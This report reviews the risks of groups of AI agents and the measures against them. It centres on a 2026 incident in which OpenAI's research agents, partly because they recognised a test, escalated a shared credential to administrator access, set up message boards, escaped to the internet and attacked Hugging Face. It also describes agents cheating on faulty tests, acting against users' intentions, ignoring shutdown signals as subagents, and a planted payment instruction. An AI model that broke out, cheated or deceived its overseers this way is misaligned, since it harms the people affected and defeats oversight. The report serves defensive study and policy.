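OpenAI's agents recognised that they were in a test and behaved badly largely because of it, whereas evaluators mostly worry that an agent will behave well when it detects that it is being watched. Making a test harder to recognise might therefore prevent some bad behaviour as well as reveal it, but it would also make the test less useful for finding out what agents do when they are trying to score well.

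### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No group of AI agents has caused a catastrophe, so there is no base rate like the one insurers use to estimate the risk of house fires. A short record without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance were 50% a year, two years would pass without a catastrophe a quarter of the time.

Past experience is even less help in choosing between the probabilities that experts consider plausible. A 5% chance of catastrophe over five years is about 1% a year, and a 10% chance is about 2%. Two years would pass without a catastrophe 98% of the time at the lower rate and 96% at the higher one. Telling the two rates apart by waiting would take many decades, and the agents would have changed completely by then.

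Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because there have been too few serious accidents to estimate their frequency directly. Instead, they estimate how often each pump and valve fails, then calculate the chance of every combination of failures that could cause a meltdown. This method depends on knowing how the failures are related, and researchers know much less about this for AI agents than engineers do for pumps.

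Near misses are probably the best substitute for a base rate. The July attack provided more information about how large groups of agents behave than any of the surveys did, but only because OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts. If companies disclose only some of their incidents, outsiders can't tell whether incidents are becoming more common or companies are just reporting more of them.

### Which developers publish tests of groups

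Anthropic has published the most, including the vending competition and the basic tests of Claude Opus 5 that Anderson found in system cards, as well as experiments on conflict, collusion, shared errors and unreliable reports. Microsoft has described its attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. OpenAI has published a long account of the July attack, but it had intended those agents to work alone, so it learned about the group by accident.

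Most of this is research that a company chose to publish, not a standard check on each new model. Anthropic's experiments compare several models, so they help show whether newer ones do better, but most of the groups contained only Claude models. Customers' agents will also interact with agents from OpenAI, Google and many smaller developers. To test such mixtures properly before release, the companies would have to give one another access to unreleased models.

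Srinivasan and colleagues found that a team of agents can do nearly as well as a single agent on one task and far worse on another, so one standard test would not be enough.

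## Measures that reduce the risk

No standard test can certify that a group of agents is safe, so anyone who runs such a group also needs safeguards for what the tests miss. Some safeguards prevent failures and others limit the damage. Researchers have tried few of them on groups of agents. The case for the rest comes from ordinary computer security, the way firms supervise their staff, and what went wrong in July 2026.

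### Errors and instructions that travel between agents

Reid and colleagues rate structured handoffs among the most useful measures for a company that runs its own agents. In a structured handoff, agents fill in forms with fixed fields instead of writing freely to one another. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. If the chatbot passes this on as a sentence, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to use a form, the booking agent sees that the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty and asks for the missing details before booking.

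The example is invented, but the problem is common. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. A form also leaves less room for a planted instruction. Forms are less flexible, though, because somebody has to design each one and agents can't pass on anything the designer left out. Two companies may also use the same field, such as "deadline", to mean different things.

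Labelling shared files with their creator and source can help agents spot false information. In the AI Village in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet went looking for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. A label on the file would have made the mistake much easier to spot. Labels take little effort to add, but they help only if agents check them.

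### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent with narrow permissions can use only the tools and data its job requires. This limits the damage whether the agent makes a mistake, obeys an attacker or decides to cheat. But the agent can easily get around these limits if it can ask another agent with broader permissions to act for it. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy. Language models are prone to becoming confused deputies because their training leads them to treat a request as coming from someone entitled to make it.

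The remedy is to check an agent's authority again at every important action, and to give each subagent only part of its orchestrator's authority. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. A check at the moment of purchase would have stopped the deal. However, each check takes a little time, and an out-of-date permission can block legitimate work.

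Checks of this kind depend on knowing which agent is making the request. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for Artifactory, the internal software store. The agents used it to set up their first message board without breaking into anything, and later exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on July 5 and 6. Two days later, an agent started another board through a route that required no credential. Giving each agent its own identity would have made the agents easier to trace and cut off, but only on routes that check identity.

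Agents' permissions also have to end. If someone shuts down an orchestrator, its subagents may carry on working unless the shutdown signal reaches them too. Reid and colleagues recommend building orchestrators to pass the signal on, and giving every subagent a time limit in case the signal fails.

### Agents that break out

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory. The company says it now runs high-risk code inside isolated virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each machine and an independent set around the whole cluster. It has removed Artifactory from the affected research system and is isolating or replacing other shared services, so that agents cannot use them as an easier way out.

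Several layers of protection work much better when agents can't share what they learn, because each agent then has to get past every layer by itself. Closing the message board may therefore have reduced the risk more than adding another layer would have.

OpenAI says that isolating its agents has taken substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. Isolation also makes agents less useful, because many tasks require the internet. Companies will be tempted to reopen connections one at a time, as OpenAI did when it gave its agents a way to install software.

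### Runaway activity

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Operators can also cap a group's total spending or the number of agents in it. An automatic halt stops all activity when it passes a threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Limits and halts sometimes block legitimate work, such as a hospital's sudden orders after a large accident.

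People may respond too slowly to alerts that need their judgment. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. At that average rate, the agents would take about 150 more actions in 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

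OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring already knowing what had happened. A lack of alarms was also only part of the problem, since staff let the test continue after the alarm in June. The new rules therefore also specify which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run.

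Monitoring has to cover totals across the group and what the agents pass to one another, as well as each agent, because a group can do harm while each member looks harmless, as with the blood reserve and the spying campaign. This produces far more material than people can read, and reviewers who face constant requests for approval tend to stop checking them properly. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests to find out how many the reviewers catch.

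### Blind spots and duties that nobody takes on

Using different models for different roles reduces the chance that all the agents make the same mistake. Models from different companies still share many errors, which limits the benefit, and mixing models often means using a weaker one for some roles. A different model is probably most useful as a checker. A checker that can only object may raise false alarms, but it can't add its own mistakes to the work.

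Making one agent responsible for safety addresses the diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on teams of agents that wrote a program for treating sepsis. The manager put one of the eight coders in charge of the finished program's safety and let it change any file. In the most successful version, the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

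The teams were compared with a range of single-agent results. One end of the range came from an agent with the usual instructions, and the other from an agent told in two extra sentences that it was responsible for safety. With both the lead and the document, teams on all five models reached this range, mostly near the top. For Mythos Preview, this closed a gap of about 59 percentage points in the share of sepsis cases caught. The worst tenth of runs improved in the same way.

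The lead alone worked well with three models but unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and the document alone helped only modestly. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager reliably closed the gap.

The lead was one of the existing coders, so the team needed no extra agent. But safer decisions cost the imaginary hospital more. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching another 59% of them means treating 16 or 17 more people at an extra $3,500 each. This adds at least $580 to the average cost per patient. A lead that can change any file also conflicts with the principle of narrow permissions, and an attacker who took it over would control the whole program. In a payment system, letting the lead stop a payment but not make one would be safer.

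### Impossible tasks and unauthorised orders

The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from agents with tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to keep to their original task even after they find exposed passwords or other agents try to persuade them to do something else.

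OpenAI's account doesn't include results from this training, but other evidence suggests that models can behave this way. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments instead of copying other agents' cheats. The likely drawback is that agents will give up too easily. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, and an agent stops on nine of those but also on 5% of the other 90. It avoids nine situations where it might have cheated, but it also abandons four or five tasks it could have solved.

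Training agents to distrust orders from their peers is more promising than training them to be suspicious of peers in general, because they can still use the information peers share. For example, an agent that ignores a peer's "GO" message can still read that peer's report that a drug label is ambiguous.

### A planted instruction in a payment team

Suppose a hospital uses four agents to pay its suppliers. An orchestrator divides the work among three subagents: one reads invoices, another checks them against orders, and the third sends money from an account that holds $2 million. An attacker has taken over a supplier's agent, which submits an invoice for $18,000. The invoice contains a hidden message saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the hospital should pay all its outstanding invoices today.

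The first handoff between agents is the best place to stop a fraudulent request to change a supplier's bank details. The agent that reads invoices fills in a form with fields only for a supplier number, an order number, an amount and a due date, so it can't pass on new bank details. It might still obey the request, but it has no permission to edit supplier records or send money. If it enters a false amount, the checking agent will find that the amount doesn't match the order.

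If the hospital lets its agents write freely to one another, the message may reach the paying agent. But the payment software only accepts accounts on an approved list that no agent can edit. To add an account, an employee has to phone the supplier on a number already in the hospital's records. This rule doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so it works even if the message fools all four agents.

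But a busy employee might skip the call and approve the attacker's account, and then the hospital can only limit its loss. A limit of $60,000 a day on all payments to newly approved accounts would hold the first day's loss to three payments of $20,000. A limit of $20,000 per payment would hardly help, since 100 payments would empty the account within minutes. The daily limit must apply to the hospital's account rather than to each paying agent. Otherwise an orchestrator that started ten paying agents could pay out $600,000 a day.

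If the bank also holds payments to new accounts for a day, staff may be able to cancel fraudulent ones before any money is lost. The hold also makes honest new suppliers wait an extra day for their money. Traceable identities wouldn't stop the theft, but they would show which agent sent the invoice, and the hospital could then warn the supplier's other customers.

### When no single organisation is in charge

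The hospital controls four of the five agents in this example. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers based on such differences in control.

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust between agents | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own claims agents | The same organisation set up every agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace | Agreed rules and a shared operator | Each company for its own agents, and the operator for what passes between them |
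| Open environments | Agents that meet on the open internet | Claims that an agent can verify, or none | Each company for its own agents; the rest needs collective action |

A company can move up a tier without noticing, for example if it builds a help desk for human customers and one of them instead sends an agent that the company doesn't control. In the middle tier, the operator can impose measures that no participant could impose alone, such as a common message format, joint tests or a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. In open environments, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible attacker. A company can then restrict its own agents to a few safe actions, or give them more freedom but have them deal with others that follow the same voluntary standards.

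Reputation systems could help unfamiliar agents deal with one another, but they are easy to cheat if new identities are easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one agent registers under many names and uses them to endorse itself. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. A reputation system that gave each agent one vote would therefore give each owner an average of 88.

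Tying each agent to a verified owner would fix this but reduce privacy. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues such identities, and a company has little reason to issue them to other people's agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that made secure web connections nearly universal by giving away the certificates they need. A second problem is that language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise an agent's record. Reid and colleagues know of no reputation system in use that solves both problems.

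A failure that spreads across several platforms would be even harder to stop. Each operator can shut down its own platform, but it is unclear who could order all of them to shut down, or whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other people's business by mistake.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest first measure, since it requires no new technology. Public databases mainly record dramatic failures that made the news, while companies don't disclose the subtler ones they find internally. The Decoder reports that METR, with the companies' cooperation, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Faster sharing of incident reports might have helped OpenAI connect the July break-in to its own agents sooner.

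### The Singapore principles and the stability of groups

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists ten principles. Three concern design: least privilege (the narrow permissions described above), traceable identity, and auditability (keeping records that others can check). Three concern testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability. Four apply once agents are running: runtime assurance (checking that an agent still behaves as intended), interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

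Nine of these could apply to an agent working alone, but multi-agent stability applies only to groups. A group is stable if a disturbance dies out instead of growing. Suppose an insurer cuts its price and 1,000 shopping agents switch to it. The insurer then raises its price, and 800 agents leave for the next-cheapest insurer, which also raises its price. If each wave is 80% as large as the one before, the switching ends after about 5,000 moves in total. If each wave is 10% larger than the one before, the waves keep growing until someone intervenes or no customers are left to switch.

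Nobody can measure the size of each wave by studying one shopping agent, because it depends on how many agents react to the same price and how the insurers respond. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole group, starting with a few agents and a few permitted actions and adding more as confidence grows. Testers should also deliberately introduce faults, such as a missing subagent, a delayed reply or two tools that return conflicting results, and check whether the group stops the fault from spreading or makes it worse.

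Once the agents are in use, a mandatory delay between a decision and the resulting transaction gives insurers and regulators time to respond. The operator can also watch for many agents switching at once and pause them if necessary.

Testing whole groups of agents is expensive because the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers have to repeat each run many times. The results also go out of date, since a booking agent tested alongside a handful of others may compete with dozens six months later. The Singapore report adds that no single developer, deployer or cloud company can ensure that agents are safe.

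### What existing law covers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits signatories that develop the most advanced models to consider a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems and the possibility of miscoordination or conflict with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. The code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

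The code applies to the developer of a model rather than to a marketplace where many companies' agents interact. It sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. In a case like the July attack, the deadline would have run only from when OpenAI recognised the attack as its own agents' work, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

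The United States relies more on voluntary standards. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents, including against threats specific to groups of agents. The next month, it began an initiative on agent standards that covers identity and common protocols. If companies adopt them, such standards could make it easier to trace agents from different companies.

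The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A company whose agent overspent would therefore have trouble escaping the deal by arguing that no employee had approved it.

Liability for injuries is harder to assign when several agents contribute. A new EU directive on defective products covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the software, and an injured person can claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. This should help patients harmed by a combination of agents. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the hospital in the payment example would have to rely on contracts or other laws.

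Even with these rules, a court might struggle to decide who is liable in the blood reserve case, because the hospital whose agent ordered last did the same thing as the others. The most obvious defendant is whoever set the 10% limit, but there may be no such person if the hospitals set their limits separately. Reid and colleagues leave this question to lawyers, along with the question of who is responsible for an agent whose owner no longer exists or has lost contact with it.

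Criminal law is also uncertain, because hacking offences usually depend on intent. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says that hacking a website is a crime only if it is done knowingly. OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Civil law can be stricter. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, although the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

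### California's lawsuit and calls for independent investigations

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's own account offers support for both sides, since the company missed several chances to stop the agents, but the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. The case could help settle how much a company must anticipate about agents it never meant to work together.

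A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence, but it takes years. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, others in the industry asked it to release the details sooner. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report, with its board's safety committee overseeing the review. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence.

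METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst. The investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

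METR's own investigation of the July attack was too short and too restricted to meet this standard. One commenter on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argued that the investigation shouldn't be called independent because OpenAI could remove material from the report. That seems too harsh, since the report contradicts OpenAI about the agents' goals. But outsiders could investigate only because OpenAI had agreed to it. Airlines, by contrast, can't edit the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports.

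Companies have some good reasons to resist disclosure, because transcripts of a successful attack could help other attackers and training data contains trade secrets. A government body could examine both in confidence. It would still need experts who understand the models, and many of those experts work for the companies under investigation.

### Proposals to slow development

For a time, OpenAI unilaterally paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the models it was preparing for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, so several proposals in 2026 called for rules that would bind all companies.

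In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

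Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In regulatory capture, an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could afford inspections that a small rival couldn't. But the plan targets the companies with the most advanced models, and a rule that applied only above a high level of capability would exempt most small firms.

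Another objection to a 90-day wait is that the United States would fall behind China. Trump has said that guardrails are acceptable only if they don't leave the country far behind. The Singapore Consensus estimates that models with freely downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese, trail the leading closed models by 3 to 12 months. The wait would use up the whole lead at the low end of that range and a quarter of it at the high end. If American companies waited before every new generation and Chinese companies never did, the lead would soon disappear. This counts against the United States waiting alone, but it is a strong argument for an international agreement, which the employees' letter asked for.

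Waiting would give companies time to test groups of agents and give defenders time to repair software. It would do less to reduce the risk from agents already in use. Some of the agents in the July attack ran on a publicly available model, and a company can go from running a hundred such agents to ten thousand without training a new model.
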